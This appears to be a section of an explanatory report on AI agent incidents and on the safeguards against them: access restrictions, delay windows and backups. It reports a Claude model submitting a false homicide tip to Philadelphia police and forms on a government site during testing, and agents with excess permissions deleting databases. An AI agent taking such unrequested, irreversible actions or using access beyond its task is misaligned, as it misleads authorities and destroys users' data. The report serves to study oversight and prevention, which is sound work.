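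Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that the company had taken more than two months to discover it. The company therefore told the police at most about 19 days after the discovery, so most of the delay occurred before it noticed the tip.

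The tip was marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and does not seem to have diverted any police resources. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The outcome was lucky, because a detective who believed the tip could have spent weeks on it before anyone withdrew it.

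Stopping the model would have required someone to step in before it submitted the form, but there was much more time to correct the mistake easily. A weekly search of the agent's records for submitted forms could have found the tip within days. Better attention would have reduced the risk, but preventing the tip would have required blocking submissions or running the tasks on copies of websites. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that a Claude model also submitted forms on an unnamed government website when it should have stopped first. Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

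### Delays, backups and access

Restricting access would probably have prevented the damage in all five incidents, and it is the only protection that works when nobody notices anything wrong. However, it also limits what the agent can do. If OpenClaw had only been able to read Yue's inbox, she would have had to archive messages herself after approving its suggestions, or grant it more access at that point. Someone also has to work out in advance which permissions a task needs. Crane had not realised what his token allowed, and according to Amazon, somebody had set up a role incorrectly.

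A delay before an action becomes final gives people more time to intervene, but it helps only if someone notices the error before the delay ends, as Crane would have. If the Philadelphia police site had let people withdraw a tip within 48 hours, that period would have ended about two months before Anthropic knew there was a tip to withdraw. Delays therefore work much better for obvious failures, such as a missing database, than for defects with no obvious symptoms, such as Lovable's reversed access check.

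A delay also has to cover every way of doing the damage. In the Railway support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had erased the contents of a database without deleting the volume that held it. The customer asked for the same kind of recovery as PocketOS. A reply called the two cases "very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards covered volume deletion but not commands run inside the database.

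Backups protect against more kinds of error because they work however the data was lost. How much they help depends on how old they are and whether the agent can reach them. With a nightly copy stored where the token had no permissions, Crane would have lost at most a day of bookings instead of temporarily losing three months of them. But a backup can't undo an email, a tip to the police or the export of 45,000 customer records.
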